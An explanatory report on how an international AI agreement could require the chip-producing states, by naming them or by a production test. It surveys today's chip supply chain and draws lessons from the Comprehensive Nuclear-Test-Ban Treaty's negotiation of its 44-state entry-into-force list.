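# Naming the Chip-Producing States an AI Agreement Needs, or Defining Them by What They Produce

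## What does it mean for an AI agreement to require the chip-producing states?

The most capable AI systems run on specialised computer chips, nearly all made by companies in a handful of countries. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would therefore count the chips, limit who may buy them, or put inspectors in the factories. A chip-making state that declined to join could undermine such an agreement. To guard against this, the drafters can provide that the agreement takes legal effect only once the states that produce advanced chips have joined. They can list those states by name or define them by a test, such as a share of world output.

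No AI treaty yet has a clause requiring the chip-producing states, whether it names them or defines them by what they produce. Most of the evidence on how the two designs work comes from treaties on nuclear testing, climate and shipping, so applying it to chips means reasoning by analogy.

### How a treaty becomes binding

A government that accepts the text of a treaty usually signs it first. Signing shows support, but in most cases it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a parliament or another domestic body approves it. It then sends its instrument of ratification to the depositary, the state or organisation that receives these documents and announces when there are enough for the treaty to enter into force. Entry into force makes the treaty legally binding on the states that have joined it.

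*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, proposes a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Under Article XIII, the Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, and each later state is bound 30 days after its own papers arrive. Any two states, such as Iceland and Uruguay, could therefore bring the treaty into force, whether or not they produce chips, and the ban would bind only those two until others joined.

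A low bar like this lets the treaty start early, so its yearly conferences can begin and other states can join an agreement that already exists. But it offers no assurance to a government worried mainly about what its rivals will do. A state with a large chip industry may be unwilling to restrain its own companies until it knows that competing producers are bound too.

Drafters can address that worry by making certain states required parties, which means the treaty cannot enter into force until all of them ratify it. But any required party can then hold up the treaty for everyone else by not ratifying, as has happened with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty.

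### Why a few states matter so much

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. A chip's designer usually has another company make it in a fab, a factory that produces chips on silicon wafers. The fab builds up the circuits layer by layer, using lithography machines that project each pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The finished chips are called leading-edge logic, the industry's term for processors made with the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume use.

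A processor also needs data at high speed, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit, which is then tested and built into a server.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful short account of how concentrated these steps are. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. On its 2025 figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC held around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic used in AI chips, and probably only two or three plants supported the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth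 memory (HBM). Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already makes some notable AI chips.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that each of the sensitive goods nuclear exporters control jointly has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because the steps after it stop if those suppliers withhold what they make.

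Suppose an agreement capped the output of AI chips and one state with leading-edge fabs stayed outside. Buyers would turn to that state's fabs, and some of the production that members gave up would move there. Scher and colleagues make a parallel argument about AI developers. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025, and they concern software companies more than fabs, but the same reasoning applies to chip production.

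An agreement may not need every chip-producing state. A fab outside it would still depend on member states for lithography machines, and often for chip designs, and those states could refuse to supply them. The case for requiring a state is therefore strongest where nobody else can replace what it makes, and weaker where it depends on members at every step. This assumes that members would be willing to cut off a valuable customer, possibly for years. A drafter who doubts that has reason to require more states from the start.

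### Two ways to write the condition

The simplest design is a named list. A drafter might write:

> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after every State listed in Annex A has deposited its instrument of ratification.

Annex A would then contain the names. The alternative is a production criterion, a test that identifies the required parties by what they produce. For example:

> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after every State whose territory accounted for more than 15 per cent of world output of leading-edge logic wafers in 2027 has deposited its instrument of ratification.

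Both clauses are invented for illustration. With the list, the hard bargaining is over the names, and afterwards anyone can check whether the condition has been met. With the criterion, governments can agree on a principle before they agree on who falls under it, but somebody must define "leading-edge", collect the output figures and certify the result. The criterion must also specify the date or year whose figures count. If it uses a fixed year, such as 2027, the required states are settled once the figures are in, much as they are with a list. A moving year, such as the latest full calendar year, could bring in a new producer, but it could also change who is required while governments are still deciding whether to ratify.

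The sample criterion above is a per-state trigger, which makes every state over the set share of production a required party. Drafters could instead use an aggregate threshold, which is met when the ratifying states together hold a set share of production. Four hypothetical states with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of world output can illustrate the difference.

| Rule | What brings the treaty into force | Required parties |
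|---|---|---|
| Per-state trigger at 15 percent | The 40, 30 and 20 percent states all ratify | Those three |
| Aggregate threshold at 60 percent | The 40 percent state ratifies with either the 30 or the 20 percent state, or the three smaller producers ratify together | None |

Under the per-state trigger, any one of the three larger producers can block the treaty by refusing, whereas under the aggregate threshold the others can go ahead without it. Actual chip production is much more lopsided than a 40, 30, 20 and 10 split, and the more lopsided it is, the less the two rules differ in practice.

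### What existing texts do

The absence of a chip-producing state would perhaps weaken the MIRI draft more than any of the other proposals. The draft's Article VI would require monitoring of AI chip production, from the fabrication of memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt production at any plant without monitoring. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-member states.

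Yet none of the draft's fifteen articles deals with signature, ratification or entry into force. This is a practical gap because several provisions depend on the date the agreement takes effect. Members have 120 days from that date to move their larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, and the first review conference comes after three years. The definition of "post-training", which has a stricter limit than training from scratch, also depends on whether a model existed before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and leave a good deal of detail to annexes and negotiators, so the omission probably does not reflect a view about chip producers.

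Article III is the nearest thing in the draft to a named list. It makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council, the governing body. The Council decides by consensus, and inspectors from both countries must approve every training run above a certain size. It is hard to see how the agreement could operate without either country, so in practice both are required. But Scher and colleagues choose them because they are the leading powers in AI, not because of their chip output. The home states of ASML and the main memory-chip makers get no initial seat.

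In the report that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may later add other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". A state that controls a chokepoint would seem to fit that description. The phrase is not in the agreement itself, though, and the report does not say how leverage would be measured or who would measure it. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which the existing Council members must adopt by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a third member. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, says the Council may never grow beyond the two. Keeping it small would let the agreement adapt faster, because fewer states would have to agree to each change.

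An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a book arguing for a halt, instead proposed a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by regional elections. This also selects by diplomatic rank. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are not among the permanent five.

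The annotations also mention a precedent closer to a production criterion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology in each region, including the production of nuclear source materials. This shows that governments have accepted a test of technical capacity instead of a list of named states, although the rule fills seats in an existing organisation and does not determine when a treaty takes effect.

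Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would build on current export controls. States could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most powerful AI systems. This gives countries that buy their chips abroad a strong reason to join, but the reason is much weaker for countries that make their own, at least while they can still get the machines and materials they need. The exporting states would also have to enforce the ban on exports to uncertified states, so the main producers would need to join before the agreement could put pressure on anyone else. An entry-into-force condition could require their participation. Alternatively, the agreement could begin with the producers that already coordinate their export controls and leave the rest for later, though it would then start as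 a bloc.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, has gone further than these proposals by producing an actual treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, but none of which has to come from a chip-producing state. By June 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, listed twenty signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, and neither China nor South Korea had signed it.

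Under that rule, the European Union, Andorra, Iceland, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the convention into force by themselves. This is a minor defect in a human rights treaty, because a state that protects people from harmful uses of AI at home does some good whether or not others follow. But a cap on chip production has far less value to the states that keep it while a major producer stays out. The convention's slow start also suggests that easy entry conditions do not guarantee that a treaty will take effect quickly.

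Talks between the United States and China have not reached the stage where an entry-into-force clause would come up. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they would also share testing methods. After the two presidents met that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

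## Which states make the chips today, and how fast is that changing?

A clause requiring the participation of today's chip producers would have to cover at least Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Taiwan makes most of the processors used for AI, South Korean companies make most of the HBM, and the Netherlands makes every EUV machine in commercial use. The United States is home to the third big HBM maker and, on the broadest count, has the second-largest capacity for making advanced processors. The case for including Japan and China is also reasonable, but it depends more on which figures a drafter uses.

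### The latest figures

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest count of fabs by location. It treats logic chips as advanced if they are made with a process below 20 nanometres. These numbers name generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and the main AI processors come from the 5-nanometre generation or below. The market research firm TrendForce, whose figures for 2023 appeared in Semiconductor Digest, used a threshold of 16/14 nanometres and looked at foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives a figure only for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI needs.

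Two kinds of lithography machine matter here, EUV and immersion. Immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet light through water. They print coarser patterns than EUV machines, but a chipmaker can get finer ones by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Chinese and Dutch output, and *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (TrendForce, 2026) covers the Japanese supplier, Nikon. For HBM, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives revenue shares estimated by the research firm Counterpoint.

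| Step | Measure and date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, all makers | Monthly capacity below 20 nm, in 8-inch wafer equivalents, September 2025 (OECD) | Taiwan 1.55 million, United States 0.84 million, China 0.39 million; South Korea below China; Japan outside the top five |
| Advanced logic, foundries | Share of capacity at 16/14 nm and below, 2023 (Semiconductor Digest) | Taiwan 68%, United States 12%, South Korea 11%, China 8% |
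| Most advanced logic | Share of chips by place of manufacture, May 2026 (Stimson Center) | Taiwan about 90% |
| EUV machines | Commercial makers, 2026 | Netherlands only; China has a prototype; Japan none |
| Immersion machines | Machines a year, 2026 (James; TrendForce) | Netherlands about 130, China about 5; Japan fewer than the Netherlands |
| HBM | Share of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Popa) | SK hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (United States) 18%; CXMT (China) at or near the start of production |

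Taiwan leads in processors on every count, but the size of its lead varies widely. The OECD lists 48 fabs that can make advanced logic, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies a world total of roughly 3.5 million. Taiwan has about 45 percent of that capacity, the United States 24 percent and China 11 percent. Much of the gap between 45 and 90 percent comes from older processes that the leading AI processors no longer use. The US share is also higher in the OECD's count than in TrendForce's, probably because TrendForce counts foundries, which mostly leaves out Intel because it makes most of its chips for itself.

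South Korea's rank is less certain. Counterpoint Research has forecast that Taiwan will have 40 percent of capacity at 10 nanometres and below in 2027, and that Taiwan and South Korea together will have 57 percent, which implies 17 percent for South Korea. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* also places South Korea alongside Taiwan, ahead of Japan and the United States. A rank below China therefore looks low for South Korea, where Samsung is based, and the OECD warns that its data on what each fab can make are probably incomplete.

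TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the market for pure foundries in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This widely quoted figure is of little use for working out which states make AI chips, because it covers all of TSMC's processes, old and new, and includes what the company makes outside Taiwan.

### Processors: more capacity in the United States

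The clearest change of the past five years is the growth of American capacity. Counterpoint Research put the US share at 18 percent in 2021 and expected it to reach 24 percent by 2027. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports a TrendForce forecast that the US share would rise from 12 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2027, while Taiwan's fell from 68 to 60 percent. A later TrendForce estimate, reported in SemiMedia, puts the US share at about 28 percent by 2030.

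The fabs planned or under construction support that last figure. The OECD expects them to add 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States, 0.47 million in Taiwan and 0.52 million across the next four economies combined. If all of them opened, the United States would have about 29 percent of the world total and Taiwan about 40 percent. Companies often delay or cancel fabs, so these figures are better treated as upper limits for the newcomers than as predictions.

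According to the Stimson Center, TSMC plans six fabs in Arizona, but only one was operating in May 2026. Its yield (the share of chips that work) was good. The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has said that moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States is impossible.

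Samsung and Intel already make chips in the United States and are expanding there, with Samsung building in Texas. The OECD attributes more than 90 percent of planned American capacity to five companies, in descending order: Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Micron and Texas Instruments mainly make memory and older kinds of chip, so the growth in total American wafer capacity overstates the growth in leading-edge logic. Van Gerven writes that TSMC and Samsung will own more than half of America's advanced foundry capacity in 2027, which matters if a treaty assigns output by ownership.

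Japan was outside the top five for advanced logic in September 2025, but the OECD expects it to rank fifth if the announced fabs open. The best-known project is Rapidus, a heavily government-backed company that aimed to begin volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Japan has not made logic near the leading edge for many years, so a drafter would be unwise to count the planned output before production begins.

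China has volume production, mostly at the foundry SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei. SMIC reaches advanced processes by exposing wafers repeatedly on immersion machines, which is slower and wastes more chips than using EUV. Counterpoint Research expected China to hold only 6 percent of capacity at 10 nanometres and below in 2027 because it lacks equipment. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* reported in September 2026 that Chinese researchers had outlined a plan to get below 3 nanometres without EUV, but no fab has adopted it for production.

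The chip industry is expanding quickly worldwide. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) cites a count by the trade association SEMI of nearly 89 fabs in the pipeline for 2026 to 2030. SEMI (2026) also expects yearly sales of chipmaking equipment to grow from $165.9 billion in 2026 to $229.5 billion in 2028. The OECD finds, though, that most of the planned wafer capacity is in the five economies that already have the most capacity of all kinds (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States).

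### Lithography: China has begun to make one kind of machine

ASML still has the monopoly on EUV machines that it had in 2021, but demand now exceeds what it can supply. The company plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV and immersion machines by about 30 percent in 2027, and customers expect shortages until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). ASML may add a further 30 percent in 2028, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*.

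China's position has changed more in immersion machines. In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had started mass production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first are due to go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The machines still need testing and remain well behind ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a handful of machines is far from supplying equipment a fab can rely on over thousands of wafers.

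China's lithography machines may also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that the country's leading immersion machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the finding is right, China would need a continuing supply of those lenses, however it obtains them, or a domestic replacement before it could make the machines in quantity.

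Chinese EUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine, but according to James, it had produced no chips by August 2026. In October 2026, a Huawei executive confirmed that work on Chinese EUV was under way (WinFuture, 2026, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*). The same month, the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source, one of the hardest parts of the machine. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while commercial sources produce hundreds.

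The startup Langdao Silex promises a commercial EUV light source in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. ASML's chief executive called Chinese progress insignificant in Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Both companies have reasons to slant their claims, since ASML has Chinese competitors and a good demonstration helps a startup attract funding. Even on Langdao Silex's timetable, the light source would arrive between 2029 and 2031 and would still have to work with the rest of the machine, so volume production on Chinese EUV machines by 2030 looks unlikely.

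### Memory: the companies change places but the state does not

HBM has moved through several generations in five years. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to make, in 2024. By 2026 both SK hynix and Samsung had moved on to its successor, HBM4, according to The Investor.

Market share is shifting rapidly between the two South Korean companies. SK hynix fell from 58 percent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 50 percent in the second, while Samsung rose from 21 percent to 33. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. This shift hardly matters for a treaty, because the two companies together held 79 percent of revenue in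 the first quarter and 83 percent in the second. The bank UBS expects them to ship about 80 percent of HBM by storage capacity in 2027.

Micron's share is harder to assign to a country. Micron is an American company, but the OECD lists it among the five largest wafer producers in Japan, and it leads the planned expansion in the United States. New American fabs would add 1.71 million wafers a month of ordinary memory capacity, second only to South Korea's 2.36 million. Some of that capacity could later make HBM.

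CXMT is making progress but is still behind. In October 2025, it planned to start mass-producing HBM3, an older generation, during 2026, according to TechNode's *China's leading DRAM maker CXMT targets up to $42 billion valuation* (2025). Later reports differ slightly. At the end of August 2026, Yim relayed a report that CXMT was already making the newer HBM3E in small quantities and would expand production in 2027. In late October, Reuters sources cited by Popa said limited production would begin within two months. By either account, CXMT is barely past the sample stage.

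Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with around 70 percent at SK hynix, and one of Popa's sources said they performed more like the older HBM3. The Investor reports that people familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders. But CXMT can build on its large business in DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM stacks are made, where it earns 10 percent of world revenue. It also has willing customers, because Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise their output and might well buy an expensive and inferior product.

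### Suppliers a short list would miss

A list drawn from the three steps in the table would leave out Germany. The German company Zeiss makes the optics in ASML's machines, and Trumpf, also German, makes the high-powered lasers that EUV needs. No other company currently supplies either at the required standard, so Germany could stop EUV machine production about as effectively as the Netherlands could.

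Japan is also more important than its processor output suggests, because it supplies chipmaking materials and equipment. It leads in silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, according to the rating agency Moody's, cited in SemiMedia's *Asia controls 75% of global chip capacity* (2025). Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of machines that apply and develop that coating. Lasertec makes the tools that inspect EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, so its government can already legally withhold many of these goods.

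The United States has similar leverage. ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops EUV light sources in San Diego, and the American companies Synopsys and Cadence supply much of the software for designing advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make equipment for other steps in the fab. These machines need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, often from the original maker. TrendForce argues that cutting off maintenance could hurt Chinese fabs for longer than a ban on new machines. This would give the supplying states some leverage over a fab outside an agreement even after it had bought all its machines.

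Chipmaking also depends on raw materials from still other countries. Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, and China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until the war in Iran halted production there in 2026. Neither case is as strong as Germany's, because other countries can produce these materials, although building up new supplies can take many years.

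A company's nationality is only a rough guide to where production happens. The American chip industry buys 95 percent of its equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68 percent of those inputs are made or assembled there, according to Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. A list of company headquarters would miss the countries where the rest are made.

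### The list a drafter might write today

The following is an inference from these figures. A drafter who wanted to name only the states hardest to replace would name Taiwan (whose legal status raises separate problems), South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Japan should probably be fifth, more for its materials and machines than for its processors. China would be sixth. Its share of advanced production is small and it still depends on foreign lithography, but it has at least a start in processors, immersion machines and HBM, so it could keep making AI chips outside an agreement for longer than most other states. Germany is the strongest candidate for a seventh name.

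The Pax Silica Declaration suggests how politics could make a list of named states differ from the states that produce chips. The declaration, an American-led statement on AI supply chains from January 2026, had 14 signatories by April, including Greece and the Philippines but not Germany. Taiwan had endorsed its principles without signing.

None of the six states looks likely to drop off a sensible named list by 2030. Germany might join the list if drafters looked further up the supply chain, and Japan's place would be more secure if Rapidus succeeded. Chinese progress in memory and immersion machines would strengthen the case for including China, even without EUV.

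A production criterion would be less stable. The sample clause in the previous section required every state with more than 15 percent of leading-edge logic. That would have covered only Taiwan on TrendForce's 2023 figures, Taiwan and the United States on the OECD's figures for 2025, and South Korea as well on Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2027. It would never cover the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines but not the processors themselves.

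Applying the same 15 percent threshold to HBM revenue would currently make South Korea and the United States required parties, if Micron's output counts as American. But Micron has only 18 percent, and it would fall below the threshold if South Korea kept its roughly 80 percent and CXMT took 6 percent by 2030. The United States would then no longer be a required party, and China still would not be one.

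## What happened when a treaty named the states it needed?

A named list stays the same when production figures change. The best-known treaty to use one is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. Its Annex 2 names 44 states that must ratify the treaty, which enters into force 180 days after the last of them does so. Thirty years later, it still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44.

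Nuclear testing is only an analogy for chipmaking, but the negotiators faced the same problem of important states that would not commit until their rivals did.

The fullest account of the talks is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson reported on them from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations and had earlier campaigned for a test ban, which may have influenced the book's conclusions about what governments would have accepted.

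### Eight states that few wanted to name

Governments negotiated the treaty between January 1994 and August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. They all knew which eight states' tests it had to stop. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, had declared nuclear weapons. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, could make them and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most other states had already promised not to acquire any.

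Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that all eight must join before the treaty took effect, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from ACRONYM, the project for which Johnson covered the talks. Britain and Russia saw the treaty mainly as a way to bind the three states outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted to bind India, Egypt wanted to bind Israel, and China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the important states joined.

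But many governments would not accept a list of just those eight. Japan and South Africa feared that placing India, Israel and Pakistan beside the five declared powers would give them a recognised nuclear status. India and Israel objected to being singled out. The governments that wanted all eight therefore looked for a more general test that all eight would meet.

The test ban's negotiators paid little attention to the clause on which ratifications the treaty needed until the last few months. Most diplomats expected to settle it easily at the end, as the Conference on Disarmament had recently done with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 states.

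### The formulas they tried

The simplest proposals required only a set number of ratifications, from any states. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60, and Japan suggested 30. Australia reasoned that no single state's politics could then hold up the treaty. A 1993 Swedish draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five declared nuclear powers, and the United States favoured something very similar.

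Russia wanted a list that would also include the other three. It proposed requiring 65 ratifications, including one from every state that the IAEA assessed as having a nuclear reactor or research programme. Britain and France first proposed requiring ratification by every member of the Conference. Weston argued that governments that had agreed a text by consensus should also ratify it. India and Pakistan were already members, and Israel was due to join when the Conference expanded. When the expansion stalled, Britain and France moved towards the reactor list, which had 68 states on it.

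At least one state on such a long list was likely to refuse, so several delegations proposed ways for the treaty to start without every listed state. Under the United States' proposals, it could start once 95 percent of the listed states had ratified, or the ratifying states could meet after two years and waive the missing ratifications, provided that all five declared nuclear powers were among them. Mexico called this proviso "multi-hostage taking", since any of the five could still block the treaty.

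In February 1996, Iran and Australia each proposed a complete draft treaty. Iran's would have taken effect once 65 of the 68 states on the reactor list had ratified. Some delegates pointed out that the three states that had not ratified could well be nuclear-armed. Australia's listed about 75 members and observers of the Conference but allowed the states that had ratified by the end of two years to bring the treaty into force among themselves. Austria suggested that ratifying states could apply the treaty provisionally while they waited for the others. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would not have the legal force to send inspectors to a state suspected of cheating.

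Britain then suggested a more direct formula in March 1996. The treaty would need every state on the IAEA's reactor list that had not pledged in another treaty to do without nuclear weapons. This described exactly eight states without naming them, but everyone could see which eight it meant. China joined India and Israel in calling it discriminatory. Israel had been willing to appear on a list of more than 40 states, where its presence revealed little about its weapons, but a list of eight would have drawn attention to an arsenal it had never admitted to having.

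The next attempt did more damage. In late May, the Dutch chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, issued a draft treaty that could take effect only if 37 particular states joined. These were the states due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, which analyses radioactive traces, as part of the system for detecting tests. Britain, which promoted the idea, argued that a state that agreed to host such a facility had already shown some commitment to the treaty. India had been cooperating on monitoring, but it responded by withdrawing all its stations from the system.

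A chip agreement could make the same mistake if it defined its required parties as the states that had accepted monitoring in their fabs. Governments with doubts about the agreement would then have a reason to keep the monitors out.

### The second chance that failed

On 20 June 1996, Ramaker proposed a staged formula in a document known as working paper 334. It kept the station list as the first condition but gave the treaty another route if that condition failed:

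1. For five years, the treaty would wait for every state on the station list.
2. If some were still missing, the treaty would enter into force automatically five years and 180 days after it opened for signature, as long as at least 75 states had ratified.
3. Any ratifying state could stop this automatic start by asking for a conference, where two-thirds of the ratifying states could still vote to go ahead.
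4. A ratifying state that disagreed with the vote could put off its own membership until the missing states joined.

The last step was meant for countries such as Pakistan and Egypt, which did not want to be bound while a neighbour was not. Earlier waiver proposals required the ratifying states to decide to start the treaty, whereas under this one it would start unless one of them objected.

India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected the plan. Johnson thinks it might have worked if Ramaker had put it in his May draft with a different list. By late June the plan was too late, too complicated, and still relied on the station list that had driven India away. ACRONYM adds that five years would have given Britain and Russia reasonable time to show that their strict approach could succeed.

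Tension in Geneva also made agreement harder. At a crowded evening meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly told the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. Around the end of that week, British ministers at a summit in Lyon told Weston to be more flexible, but Ramaker was already finishing his text.

### How a formula became 44 names

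Ramaker's text of 28 June abandoned the monitoring stations and combined two of the older ideas, Conference membership and reactors. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, hosts an article-by-article analysis of the treaty that explains the formula. A state is a required party if it meets three conditions:

1. It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996. The Conference had admitted 23 new members the day before, including Israel, so this date took in all eight of the states that mattered most.
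2. It appeared in the IAEA's list of states with nuclear power reactors, in the edition of April 1996, or in its list of states with research reactors, in the edition of December 1995. This gave the test some connection with nuclear technology, though an indirect one.
3. It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session, a condition that kept out Yugoslavia.

Annex 2 sets out this formula and then lists the 44 states that met it. The formula relies on specific editions of IAEA publications, so later editions do not change the list. Belarus, for example, joined the Conference in the 1996 expansion and has had a nuclear power plant since 2020, but it is not a required party. Zaire remains a required party under its new name, the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

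An advantage of this design is that there has been no dispute about which 44 states the treaty needs. The criterion served its purpose during the negotiations, when it gave governments a principle they could defend instead of a bare list of eight states.

But the principle also brought in 36 other states, and each gained the same power to hold up the treaty. Bangladesh complained in August 1996 that it had no nuclear ambitions and, as one of the world's poorest countries, would have to consider the cost of joining. It ratified in 2000, Colombia in 2008 and Indonesia in 2012. Egypt, Iran and North Korea have still not ratified, so the treaty would remain blocked even if all the original eight joined.

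North Korea complicates this criticism. It was a member of the NPT in 1996, so Britain's formula for the eight would have left it out, but it has since carried out six nuclear tests. The broader formula included it, although this was more luck than foresight.

### India's objection

India's two main complaints were that the treaty contained no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm and that its entry-into-force clause put pressure on a state that had said it did not want to join. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, records that India considered the clause unprecedented in multilateral practice and contrary to customary international law. In August, Ghose proposed replacing the clause with a requirement for any 65 ratifications.

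Ramaker tried to reassure India by putting on record that the clause did not affect any state's right to decide whether to join and did not allow for sanctions by the UN Security Council. This was a reasonable answer to the legal complaint, because a state on the list has no duty to ratify, but it did not address the political complaint, since everybody would now blame India for the delay if it refused.

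India then used the Conference's consensus rule to block the text. To get round this, Belgium had the draft issued as an official Conference document, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told the Assembly that as long as the text contained the clause, "this Treaty will never enter into force", and it still has not entered into force.

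The clause's effect on India's decision is hard to judge. Many diplomats believed that India had already decided to stay out, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. ACRONYM leaves open whether the clause caused India's veto or was an excuse for it. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in early June 1996 that India was unlikely to sign, and that requiring it to do so would turn the treaty into a heated domestic issue there. On that view, the drafters should have left India room to join quietly later.

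### Who is still missing

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. Only 35 of those ratifications count towards entry into force. The other 144, including Tonga's, add political support but do not bring it any closer.

Of the nine missing states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The dates in the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) show that ratification slowed. Thirty of the 44 had ratified by the end of 2000, six more followed over the next 12 years, and none has since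 Indonesia in February 2012.

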